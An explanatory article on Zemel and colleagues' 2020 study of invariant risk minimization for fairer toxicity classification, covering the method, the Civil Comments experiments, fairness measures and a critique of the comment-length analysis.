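# Richard Zemel's work on invariant learning for fair toxicity classification

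## What problem did the study address, and how is invariant risk minimization meant to solve it?

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* is a machine learning paper by Robert Adragna, Elliot Creager, David Madras and Richard Zemel, who all worked in the University of Toronto's computer science department at the time. It appeared in late 2020 at *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The paper examines why toxicity classifiers, which label online comments toxic or non-toxic, tend to flag harmless comments about groups such as Muslims or Black people. It tests whether invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method meant for data that change between training and use, also makes these classifiers fairer. IRM improved fairness on most measures in the test, though apparently in part by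 relying on comment length.

Zemel moved to Columbia University in 2021. According to Columbia Engineering's profile page *Richard Zemel*, Zemel is the Trianthe Dakolias Professor of Engineering and Applied Science and directs ARNI, a US research institute for artificial and natural intelligence. Zemel previously co-founded the Vector Institute in Toronto and was its research director.

The 2020 paper brought together earlier work on fairness and on shortcut learning. Zemel was a co-author of *Fairness through Awareness* (2011), and in 2018 and 2019 he published two papers on "fair representations" with Madras, Creager and others. Creager (2023) describes the 2018 method in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, a doctoral thesis that Zemel supervised. One network condensed each person's record into a set of features, and a second was trained to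 predict the person's demographic group from those features, while the first was trained to make those predictions fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), with Zemel among the senior authors, defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from them. Its standard example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relies on the grass.

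### Identity as a sign of toxicity

A toxicity classifier can wrongly learn to treat a mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. The study used Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments on online news articles. Annotators rated the comments for toxicity, meaning roughly rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. For part of the collection, they also recorded which demographic groups each comment was about. Adragna and colleagues report that about 28% of the comments about Black people are labeled toxic, compared with about 11% of comments overall.

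In the data, comments about Black people are labelled toxic two and a half times as often as the average comment. A classifier can also use the rest of the text, but the identity still adds some accuracy, so ordinary training will tend to use it. The classifier then gives the 72% of these comments that are not toxic a higher chance of being toxic because of their subject. Some of the gap may come from the labelling, as the authors cite earlier research which found that annotators of social media text tend to label material about such groups toxic.

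Adragna and colleagues cite Perspective API as a system that ran into this difficulty. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free toxicity-scoring service in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that, in Jigsaw's own early evaluations, Perspective API gave toxic scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day.

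The study's argument starts from the fact that a rule based on identity is fragile as well as unfair. Adragna and colleagues contrast a white supremacist internet forum, whose members routinely disparage ethnic minorities, with a forum that welcomes diversity. A mention of a non-white identity may predict toxicity very well on the first forum, but it is a much weaker predictor on the second. A classifier that had learned the first forum's pattern would systematically misjudge comments about minorities on the second.

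### Ordinary training and environments

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. "Risk" is the average loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. ERM pools all the training data and picks the model with the lowest average loss. That model can use any feature that lowers the average, even if the feature won't still be informative next year or on another website.

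A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. Researchers can't distinguish such a link from a dependable one using a single pooled dataset. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IRM, points out that researchers make this problem worse by shuffling their data before splitting them into training and test sets, because shuffling destroys the record of how the data varied from one source to another.

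Their remedy is to keep the sources apart. An environment, in their sense, is one of several datasets for the same task, collected under different conditions, in which some correlations differ in strength. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from a second country do. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both, but the two figures disagree, and the disagreement is evidence that the link depends on circumstances. The shape of a cow stays the same. For toxicity, Adragna and colleagues suggest that the sub-forums of a site like Reddit could serve as natural environments, since topics and attitudes vary so much among them. (Their own experiment used artificial ones.)

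### How IRM works

IRM splits the model into two parts. The first is a representation, written Φ, which turns each comment into a set of features. The second is a classifier, w, which turns those features into a prediction. Write Rₑ for the risk in environment e. IRM then looks for the Φ and w that

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), the total risk over the training environments,

subject to the condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of those environments.

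The first line is more or less ordinary training, and the condition is the new part. Suppose we freeze the representation and train a new classifier on each of two environments separately. If the two classifiers differ, the representation contains a feature whose relation to the label has shifted, and the condition rules that representation out. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for the usual loss functions, the condition amounts to requiring that examples with the same feature values have the same average label in every environment.

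Their test case, Colored MNIST, illustrates the condition using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour is therefore a better guide than shape during training, at 85% on average, but a much worse one in the test environment.

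Colour does not meet the condition, because the chance that a red image is labelled "high" is about 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour can be the best in both. Shape does meet it, because the chance that a high digit is labelled "high" is 75% in both. The method does not require anyone to specify in advance which feature is spurious.

### The practical version, IRMv1

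The condition is hard to impose directly, because checking it means solving a separate training problem in each environment for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. They also observed that one can rescale w in any way and undo the rescaling inside Φ, so w might as well be a fixed number. They set it to 1, which leaves Φ to produce the final score by itself. The result, IRMv1, is the version that Adragna and colleagues used:

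minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to w at w = 1.

(The 2020 paper mistakenly prints "max" in this formula where the original has "min".) The experimenter chooses the number λ, which sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to plain accuracy. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ERM.

The gradient measures how multiplying all the model's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would change the risk in one environment. If the gradient is zero, neither change would help, because the scores are already as confident as the evidence in that environment warrants. If the gradient is zero in every environment, w = 1 is the best scaling in all of them at once, which is the original condition reduced to a single adjustable number.

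Suppose a model for Colored MNIST uses only colour, giving red images a score of +a and green ones −a, and let s be the probability it assigns to the label that the colour suggests. With the standard logarithmic loss, the gradient in an environment where colour agrees with the label a fraction q of the time is a(s − q). ERM on the pooled data gives s = 0.85, the average of the two environments' q values, 0.8 and 0.9, which corresponds to a score of about 1.73. The gradient is then +0.087 in the first environment, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. These cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the model unchanged. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding, so they do not cancel. A model that uses only shape, with s = 0.75, has a gradient of zero in both environments. Its risk without the penalty is higher, but once λ exceeds about 20, its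 total with the penalty is lower than that of any model that uses only colour.

By the same arithmetic, a model that gives every image a score of 0 also has a gradient of zero everywhere, since a = 0, so it incurs no penalty even though it predicts nothing. Only the first term of the formula, the plain risk, counts against it. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and left open whether there might be other unwanted solutions that neither term rules out.

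IRM worked on Colored MNIST. The ERM model correctly classified 87.4% of images from the training environments but only 17% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment. A model that ignores colour could score at most 75%, and one given greyscale images reached 73%, so IRM achieved most of the accuracy possible without using colour.

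These results date from 2019 and come from a task built to suit the method, and the theory behind them was incomplete. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones, but their proof covers only linear models and requires more environments as the representation grows. They observed that two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, but did not prove it. In 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems of the kind that motivated it, and can then do worse than ERM. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel beat IRM on the standard Colored MNIST task with a method that finds its own environments, but their method did poorly when the labels contained little noise.

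Before the toxicity study, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) had applied the design to text, using punctuation in place of colour when classifying sentences as positive or negative. Adragna and colleagues used identity mention instead. This is a harder case because a comment can be about Muslims without containing any particular word, whereas a colour or punctuation mark is easy to see.

### Two measures of fairness

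Neither term in the IRMv1 formula refers to a demographic group. The method is designed only to find features whose relationship to the label is stable across environments, so researchers have to measure afterwards whether the resulting classifier treats groups alike. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested a more direct approach, treating each group as its own environment, but Adragna and colleagues used environments that differed in how strongly identity correlated with toxicity.

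They measured fairness with two distances. Write Y = 1 for a comment that is toxic according to the annotators, Ŷ = 1 for one that the classifier labels toxic, and Z = 1 for a comment that mentions the identity in question. The demographic parity distance is the gap between the two groups of comments in the share labelled toxic:

ΔDP = | P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1) |

The equalized odds distance compares errors instead. It averages the gap in false positive rates (harmless comments labelled toxic) and the gap in false negative rates (toxic comments let through):

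ΔEO = ½ | P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0, Y=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1, Y=0) | + ½ | P(Ŷ=0 | Z=0, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=0 | Z=1, Y=1) |

Both run from 0, which is perfectly fair by that definition, to 1, often written as 0% to 100%. Here is an invented case with 100 comments in each group:

| | With identity mention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 40 | 20 |
| Toxic comments let through | 4 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| Harmless comments | 60 | 80 |
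| Harmless comments labelled toxic | 18 (30%) | 8 (10%) |
| All comments labelled toxic | 54 | 24 |

The false positive rates differ by 20 points and the false negative rates by 10, so the equalized odds distance is 15%. The demographic parity distance is 54 minus 24, or 30%.

A classifier that made no mistakes would reduce the first figure to zero, but the second would still be 20%, because 40 of the comments in one group are toxic and only 20 in the other. In the unadjusted Civil Comments data, the corresponding shares are about 28% and 11%, so a classifier that agreed with every annotation would have a demographic parity distance of roughly 17% for comments about Black people.

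## How was the experiment built, and what did it find?

### The comments and the model

Adragna and colleagues used the roughly 450,000 comments in Civil Comments that annotators had labeled according to which of 32 groups they were about. They built four identities from these groups: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ (five of the dataset's categories for sexual orientation and gender) and neurodiverse (mental illness, and intellectual or learning disabilities). They ran a separate experiment for each identity and left out comments about more than one of the four.

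Toxicity and identity annotations are both scores between 0 and 1. The team treated a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, but as mentioning an identity if its score for that identity was above 0, because so few comments had positive scores for any identity. Some comments counted as mentioning an identity therefore have only a faint connection to it.

The team used Sentence-BERT, a pre-trained language model, to convert each comment into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Comments with similar meanings get similar vectors. The team then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on these vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the comment is toxic. The ERM and IRM classifiers both have this form and differ only in the formula minimized in training.

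The researchers chose logistic regression, although much more complex models already did better on many language tasks in 2020. They reasoned that a model that can express only simple rules is more likely to absorb a strong spurious correlation, so it should gain more from IRM's penalty. They attribute this idea to Arjovsky and colleagues, whose paper ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students agree that simple models tend to stick to spurious correlations. But the students also conclude that IRM has a better chance with more flexible models, and that with simple ones they would reduce the penalty and fall back on ERM. Choosing logistic regression therefore made ERM likely to fail without making IRM likely to succeed.

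### Three artificial environments

For each identity, the team drew three environments of equal size from the data. In every environment half the comments are toxic and half mention the identity, and only the overlap between the two halves varies. Call a comment "matching" if it is toxic and mentions the identity, or is harmless and does not. Call it "opposing" otherwise. Opposing comments make up 20% of the first training environment, 10% of the second and 90% of the test environment, the same proportions as in Colored MNIST. With 1,000 comments in each environment, the numbers are:

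| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, identity mentioned (matching) | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless, identity not mentioned (matching) | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Toxic, identity not mentioned (opposing) | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Harmless, identity mentioned (opposing) | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Accuracy of the rule "toxic if the identity is mentioned" | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A classifier that used only identity would be right 85% of the time on the pooled training data and 10% of the time on the test data.

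The two training columns also show why IRM should avoid that rule. In the first training environment, 400 of the 500 comments that mention the identity are toxic, so the odds are 4 to 1. A logistic regression's score is the logarithm of the odds, so the best score based on identity alone is ln 4 = 1.39 for comments that mention the identity and −1.39 for those that don't. In the second environment, the odds are 9 to 1 and the best scores are ln 9 = 2.20 and −2.20. No single weight on identity can produce the best scores in both environments, so the IRM penalty discourages using identity here, as it discouraged using colour in Colored MNIST.

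Other features of the text can avoid the penalty because the team changed only the proportions of the four kinds of comment. For example, an insult predicts toxicity equally well in all three environments if it appears equally often in toxic comments with and without the identity, and equally often in harmless comments with and without it. Unlike Arjovsky and colleagues, the team did not flip any labels at random, reasoning that toxicity ratings are already noisy.

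### Accuracy

The team trained each model on 80% of the comments in the two training environments. They measured in-distribution accuracy on the other 20% and out-of-distribution accuracy on the whole test environment. These are the average percentages over ten runs:

| Identity | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, out-of-distribution | IRM, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
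| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM scored 3 to 6 points lower than the baseline in-distribution. In the test environment it scored 9.9 points higher for Black, 8.4 for Muslim and 4.8 for LGBTQ, and it was also fairer on most measures. For neurodiverse it scored half a point lower, well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.2 points). The team chose both methods' settings partly by their test accuracy, so all the out-of-distribution figures may somewhat overstate performance.

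An IRM score of 58% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. To judge how much better it could have been, the researchers needed to know how well a classifier could do without using identity at all. Nobody can remove identity from a comment as cleanly as Arjovsky and colleagues removed colour from their images. Adragna and colleagues point out that a comment tagged as being about Muslims might discuss politics in a Muslim-majority country, tell immigrants to go home or wish readers a happy Eid.

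They instead trained a logistic regression on about 26,000 comments that mention no demographic group, half of them toxic. It classified 80.3% of held-out comments correctly, and they used that figure as the upper limit for IRM's accuracy. The limit is a rough estimate, because comments about a group may be harder to judge or have less reliable labels than other comments.

For the Black identity group, ERM fell 32.1 points short of this ceiling, and IRM's gain of 9.9 points closed about 31% of the gap. IRM closed 26% of the gap for the Muslim group, 20% for the LGBTQ group and none for the neurodiverse group. On Colored MNIST, it closed 89% of the gap between ERM and the greyscale model.

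The authors suggest that the benefit was smaller because identity is harder to detect than colour, which forces ERM to rely partly on other features. That would explain why ERM scored at least 48% rather than near 10%, but not why IRM stopped around 60% when 80% seemed possible.

A more recent experiment suggests other causes. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, also trained a simple linear classifier on vectors from a fixed language model. One task was to predict from a short biography which of two professions a person had. The person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. The classifier had to infer gender from the text, as it had to infer identity in the toxicity study. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, ERM scored 43.4% in the test, somewhat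 worse than on the toxicity data, but IRM scored 78.8%.

So having to infer the attribute does not by itself impair IRM's performance, although pronouns and names make gender fairly easy to infer. Professions also have distinctive vocabulary, which gives IRM a strong alternative to gender. The two training environments differed by 19 percentage points, compared with 10 in the toxicity study. In separate experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as that difference grew.

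### Giving the model the identity

IRM's advantage on the toxicity data was modest, so Adragna and colleagues wanted to check its cause. They repeated the experiment with a number added to each comment's vector (1 if the annotators had linked the comment to the identity, 0 if not). This clearer signal should lower ERM's accuracy in the test environment if ERM relied on identity, and should leave IRM's accuracy unchanged if IRM did not use identity.

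| Identity | ERM, identity given | Change | IRM, identity given | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38.8% | −9.4 | 56.0% | −2.1 |
| Muslim | 40.2% | −8.4 | 55.5% | −1.5 |
| LGBTQ | 41.3% | −14.4 | 58.4% | −2.1 |
| Neurodiverse | 47.0% | −16.0 | 56.8% | −5.7 |

ERM lost 12 points on average and IRM lost about 3. The authors conclude that IRM's predictions still depend on identity, but less than ERM's do. This is good evidence for their explanation of why IRM did better, because the only thing that changed was how easily the models could detect identity.

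The neurodiverse row may also explain why IRM showed no advantage in the main experiment. ERM's accuracy fell most in that row, and IRM led by almost 10 points when the identity was given. Perhaps the Sentence-BERT vectors contained little information about whether a comment concerned mental illness or a learning disability. If so, ERM could not rely much on the identity in the main experiment, and IRM had little to correct.

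### Was IRM relying on comment length?

The authors suspected that IRM used the length of the comment in place of identity. To test this, they replaced Sentence-BERT with FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They added up each comment's word vectors in one version and averaged them in another, and again supplied the identity as an extra number.

The average is just the sum divided by the number of words, so both vectors point in the same direction. The authors take this to mean that they have the same semantic content. The sum, however, tends to be larger for longer comments. They therefore attributed any difference in the results to length. The accuracies, in percent and averaged over the four identities, were:

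| Word vectors | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, out-of-distribution | IRM, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 84.5 | 80.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Averaged | 85.1 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 |

With averaged vectors, IRM did no better than guessing even in-distribution, and ERM's test accuracy fell almost to the 10% of a classifier that uses only identity. Adragna and colleagues concluded that the averaged vectors contained no invariant feature for IRM to use, and that the missing feature was most likely length.

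The experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than the table suggests. The paper does not report a classifier trained on length alone, so it does not show that length predicts toxicity well enough to account for IRM's accuracy. The doubts below come from reading the design alongside other research, not from repeating the experiment.

Averaged word vectors retain some information about sentence length. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length bands using only the average of their word vectors. The classifiers were right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one made little difference, so the classifiers were not just recognizing words typical of long sentences.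 They seem to work mainly because positive and negative values increasingly cancel out as more words are averaged, which gives longer sentences shorter vectors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, confirmed that averaged FastText vectors predict length well.

This objection is limited because a logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, and the vector's overall size is not such a sum. Averaged vectors may therefore reflect text length in a form that the classifier in the toxicity study could not easily use.

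Scale is a more serious problem. For a 50-word comment, the averaged vector is one fiftieth the size of the summed one, while the identity input is still 0 or 1. To have the same effect on the score, the weights on the text must be 50 times as large. The team also used L2 regularization, which penalizes each weight in proportion to its square, so the penalty on the text weights would be 2,500 times as large. Averaging therefore pushes the model to rely on the identity input, even if the text is as informative as before. Multiplying all the averaged vectors by one constant would have restored their scale without restoring the information about length, but the authors do not report trying this.

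The ERM results fit this explanation. With averaged vectors, ERM scored 85.1% in-distribution and 12.0% out-of-distribution, almost exactly what identity alone would give, so it hardly used the text. Yet Adi and colleagues found that averaged vectors are very good at recording which words a sentence contains, so insults should have been detectable, and the comments' words very likely gave some indication of toxicity. With summed vectors, ERM scored 56.5% in the test, compared with an average of 41.8% using Sentence-BERT and the same identity input. This is what one would expect if the large summed vectors made the identity input less important.

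IRM's score of 50% could follow from the same problem. If the text is too weak a signal to use, identity is the only input left. At λ = 100, the smallest penalty weight the team considered, the IRMv1 formula gives a classifier based on identity a total loss of about 2.3, compared with about 1.4 for one that gives every comment a score of zero. IRM would therefore move towards the second, a useless solution that Arjovsky and colleagues had warned about. Giving every comment the same label yields exactly 50% accuracy on a test set that is half toxic, which matches IRM's reported score of 50.0% with a standard deviation of zero.

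It is also unclear how far the FastText result applies to the main experiment. The version of Sentence-BERT used there also averages its word vectors, so by the paper's reasoning it should have discarded length too, yet IRM reached 57% to 62.5% with it. One possible explanation is that Sentence-BERT computes each word's vector in context, so the average may retain more information about length. IRM could then still have used length in the main experiment, but the comparison of sums and averages is weak evidence that it did.

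The authors warn that a feature such as comment length can be invariant across the training environments without causing toxicity. Length might also be a poor guide to toxicity on Twitter, which tightly limits how long comments can be. They advise choosing training environments diverse enough that the only stable features are those inherent to toxicity.

Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments show how much that choice matters. In one, a classifier sorted plot descriptions into thrillers and romances. The experimenters selected the training data so that romances tended to have long descriptions and thrillers short ones, in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. The test set contained only romances with short descriptions and thrillers with long ones. ERM scored 20.9% and IRM 70.1%, so IRM can learn to disregard length when its link to the label varies during training. Adragna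 and colleagues deliberately varied only the link between identity and toxicity, which gave IRM little signal for discarding length.

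## Why would a classifier that generalizes better also be fairer?

### The fairness results

Adragna and colleagues computed both fairness distances on the test environment, where the link between identity and toxicity runs the opposite way from training. These are the averages over ten runs, in percent, with 0 as perfectly fair:

| Identity | Equalized odds, ERM | Equalized odds, IRM | Demographic parity, ERM | Demographic parity, IRM |
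|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.6 | 29.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 38.2 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 26.9 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

IRM's equalized odds distance was 15 to 20 points lower than ERM's for three of the four identities. For neurodiverse, it was 1.9 points lower, which is less than the variation between runs. The IRM classifiers were still far from fair, with error rates that differed between the two groups of comments by 24 to 33 points on average. The demographic parity distance fell for Black and Muslim, hardly changed for neurodiverse, and rose for LGBTQ.

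Zemel and his coauthors expected IRM to be fairer than ERM because ERM applies the pattern it learned in training to the test data. It therefore labels harmless comments about the group toxic and misses toxic comments about other subjects. They suggest that fairness and accuracy may therefore improve together under some changes in the data. The link is closer in this experiment, where the equalized odds figures follow almost entirely from the accuracy figures.

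### Deriving the fairness figures from the accuracy figures

The derivation is arithmetic on the published averages and does not appear in the paper. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on matching comments (toxic with an identity mention, or harmless without one) and d its accuracy on opposing comments. If opposing comments make up a share p of an environment, then

accuracy = (1 − p)a + pd = a − p(a − d).

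The share p averages 0.15 over the two training environments and is 0.9 in the test environment. In-distribution accuracy is therefore 0.85a + 0.15d, and out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.1a + 0.9d. They differ by 0.75(a − d), so dividing the published difference by 0.75 gives a − d.

This gap is closely related to equalized odds. On matching comments, the possible errors are false negatives with an identity mention and false positives without one. On opposing comments they are the reverse. Writing FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, with 1 for comments that mention the identity and 0 for the rest,

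a − d = ½(FPR₁ − FPR₀) + ½(FNR₀ − FNR₁).

If the classifier is more likely to predict "toxic" whenever a comment mentions the identity, both brackets are positive and the right-hand side equals the equalized odds distance.

For Black, the calculation gives (85.3 − 48.2) / 0.75 = 49.5 for ERM, compared with a published 49.6, and 30.0 for IRM, compared with 29.8. The largest discrepancy across all eight classifiers is 1.3 points. The fairness and robustness results therefore measure nearly the same thing here, so the equalized odds results add little independent evidence for IRM.

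The same equations give a and d separately. For Black, ERM was right on about 93% of matching comments and 43% of opposing ones, and IRM on 85% and 55%. IRM gave up 8 points on matching comments to gain 12 on opposing ones, and the test set contains nine times as many opposing comments. On a test set with no correlation between identity and toxicity (p = 0.5), the same figures imply these accuracies:

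| Identity | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Muslim | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| LGBTQ | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Neurodiverse | 73.7% | 72.0% |

IRM's accuracy lead shrinks from 8 to 10 points to about 2 on the Black and Muslim data, and IRM falls slightly behind on the LGBTQ data. Most of the accuracy gain therefore depends on the reversal. The equalized odds gain does not, because the equalized odds distance compares error rates separately within toxic and harmless comments, and changing the proportions of the four kinds of comment doesn't change those rates.

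A classifier can also lower its equalized odds distance just by getting worse. One that gives every comment the same label has a distance of 0. IRM lowered the distance with less loss of accuracy than random labeling would cause. For LGBTQ, replacing 37% of ERM's labels with coin tosses would cut the distance from 38% to 24%, about the same as IRM's, but would lower accuracy on the uncorrelated test from 71% to 63%. IRM's implied accuracy on that test is 70%.

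### Why demographic parity misleads on this test set

In the test environment, 90% of the comments without an identity mention are toxic, compared with 10% of those with one. A perfect classifier would label those shares toxic, so its demographic parity distance would be 80%. A classifier that used only identity would label every comment that mentions the group toxic and no others, for a distance of 100% in the opposite direction. The distance must therefore pass through zero as a classifier improves from the second case to the first.

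This explains the LGBTQ exception. The share of comments labelled toxic among those without the identity, minus the share among those with it, is 1.8d − 0.2a − 0.8. This difference is −4.7% for ERM, which still labelled comments about LGBTQ people toxic slightly more often than others. For IRM it is +8.1%. IRM had moved past zero towards the 80% that correct labels would give, which is a loss of fairness by this measure. The low values for Black and Muslim are no great achievement either, since those classifiers had only moved about as far as zero.

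The four ERM distances are 20.7%, 19.6%, 4.7% and 11.2% when recomputed this way, so the published parity values appear to be half of what the paper's formula gives.

### When fairness guarantees stable accuracy

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove a general version of the link between equalized odds and robustness. They use a strict form of equalized odds called separation, which requires the classifier's scores for toxic comments to have the same distribution whether or not the comments mention an identity, and likewise for harmless comments. They show that a classifier that satisfies separation has the same risk in every environment, provided that only the link between identity and label changes.

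The proof splits the risk into four parts. Let R₁₀ be the average loss on comments that mention the identity (Z = 1) and are harmless (Y = 0), and define R₀₀, R₀₁ and R₁₁ in the same way. The risk in an environment is then

R = P(Y=0) · [ P(Z=0 | Y=0) · R₀₀ + P(Z=1 | Y=0) · R₁₀ ] + P(Y=1) · [ P(Z=0 | Y=1) · R₀₁ + P(Z=1 | Y=1) · R₁₁ ].

Changing the link between identity and toxicity changes only the weights inside the square brackets. Separation makes the two losses in each bracket equal, and the weights in each bracket always add up to 1, so changing the weights doesn't change the value of any bracket or the total.

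Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 20% of harmless comments toxic, whether or not they mention the identity. In the first training environment, 100 of the 500 harmless comments mention the identity, compared with 450 of the 500 in the test. The classifier mislabels 100 harmless comments in each.

The proof holds only if the share of toxic comments stays fixed and each of the four kinds of comment keeps the same content. Adragna and colleagues met both conditions by resampling on label and identity. Real forums may not meet them, because harmless comments about Black people on a hostile forum probably read differently from those on a welcoming one. Resampling has limits even in a laboratory. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing a dataset often fails to remove the unwanted dependency from the process that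 generated the data and can interfere with other remedies such as regularization.

The theorem does not hold in reverse, because a classifier can be equally accurate in every environment and still be less accurate on comments about one group. A classifier that mislabels 30% of both the toxic and the harmless comments that mention an identity, but only 10% of other comments, would score 80% in all three environments of the toxicity study, but its equalized odds distance would be 20%.

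Makar and D'Amour rule out such cases for the best possible risk-invariant predictor, which they prove satisfies separation. Their proof needs the stronger assumptions that the label and the group both cause the input, and that part of the input reflects the label alone. They give the example of a chest X-ray, where pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect the image but interact little. They warn that the second assumption fails for heart conditions, which look very different on a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's. Toxicity seems closer to the heart example, because a slur expresses both hostility and identity in one word. It is also unclear whether toxicity causes the text, since annotators assign the label after reading it.

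They also prove that demographic parity conflicts with the best risk-invariant predictor whenever the label and the group are correlated. On the toxicity study's test set, a classifier that was right on 80% of comments in every combination of label and group would have an equalized odds distance of 0 and a demographic parity distance of 48%.

Separation lowers accuracy on data that resemble the training data, because the most accurate predictor on such data uses identity. IRM's lower in-distribution accuracy is consistent with this.

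### Environments are not identity groups

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel approached the link from the methods themselves. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, they observe that robustness methods and fairness criteria often equalize the same statistic. Robustness researchers equalize it across environments, and fairness researchers across demographic groups. Their comparison includes these pairs:

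| What has to be equal | Robustness method | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Risk extrapolation | Equal loss for each group |
| Average label among examples with the same features | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| Average prediction among examples with the same true label | Conditional adversarial training | Equalized odds |

IRM corresponds to a fairness criterion called group sufficiency, which requires comments with the same score to be equally likely to be toxic in every group. If 70% of the comments about Muslims with a certain score are toxic, then 70% of the other comments with that score must be toxic too. Equalized odds instead compares the scores of comments that have the same true label, and the two criteria usually conflict when the groups differ in how often comments are toxic.

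Suppose a classifier run on 1,000 test comments catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. Of the 130 flagged comments that mention the identity, 40 (31%) are toxic. Of the 370 other flagged comments, 360 (97%) are toxic. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of toxicity when a comment mentions the identity.

IRM improved equalized odds because of how the toxicity study defined its environments. Each environment contained comments with and without the identity, rather than a single identity group. The environments differed in how well identity predicted toxicity, so the IRM penalty discouraged the classifier from using identity.

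Whether IRM discourages or permits the use of identity depends on how researchers define the training environments. The team could have used the two identity groups as environments, an option that Arjovsky and colleagues had raised. In the pooled training data, 85% of the comments that mention the identity are toxic, compared with 15% of the rest. A classifier that gave every comment in the first group an 85% probability of being toxic, and every comment in the second 15%, would be correctly calibrated in both groups. Its IRMv1 penalty would then be zero, even though it used only identity.

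In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) define environments by sensitive attributes such as gender and race. Their method, a variant of IRM, keeps only features whose variability and whose covariance with the label are the same in every training environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error. With a further assumption about the predictor's form, it is also multi-calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate on average in every environment, including new ones. Multi-calibration is related to group sufficiency, so it would not guarantee equal false positive rates.

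The main condition is diversity, which means that any feature whose behaviour changes in some future environment must already vary among the training environments. Comment length would fail this condition in the toxicity study if its link to toxicity were the same in all the training environments but different on another website. FAIRM's proofs are more complete than IRM's, but Li and Zhang tested FAIRM with linear models on synthetic data and on MNIST digits, not on comments.

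### When does removing group information help?

IRM discards identity only indirectly, whereas fair representation learning, which Zemel helped to found, removes group information deliberately. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves that this removal cannot improve predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. Removing group information has an effect only if that information helps to predict the label in training, and it does no harm only if the information is useless in the test, so both conditions cannot hold when the distributions are the same.

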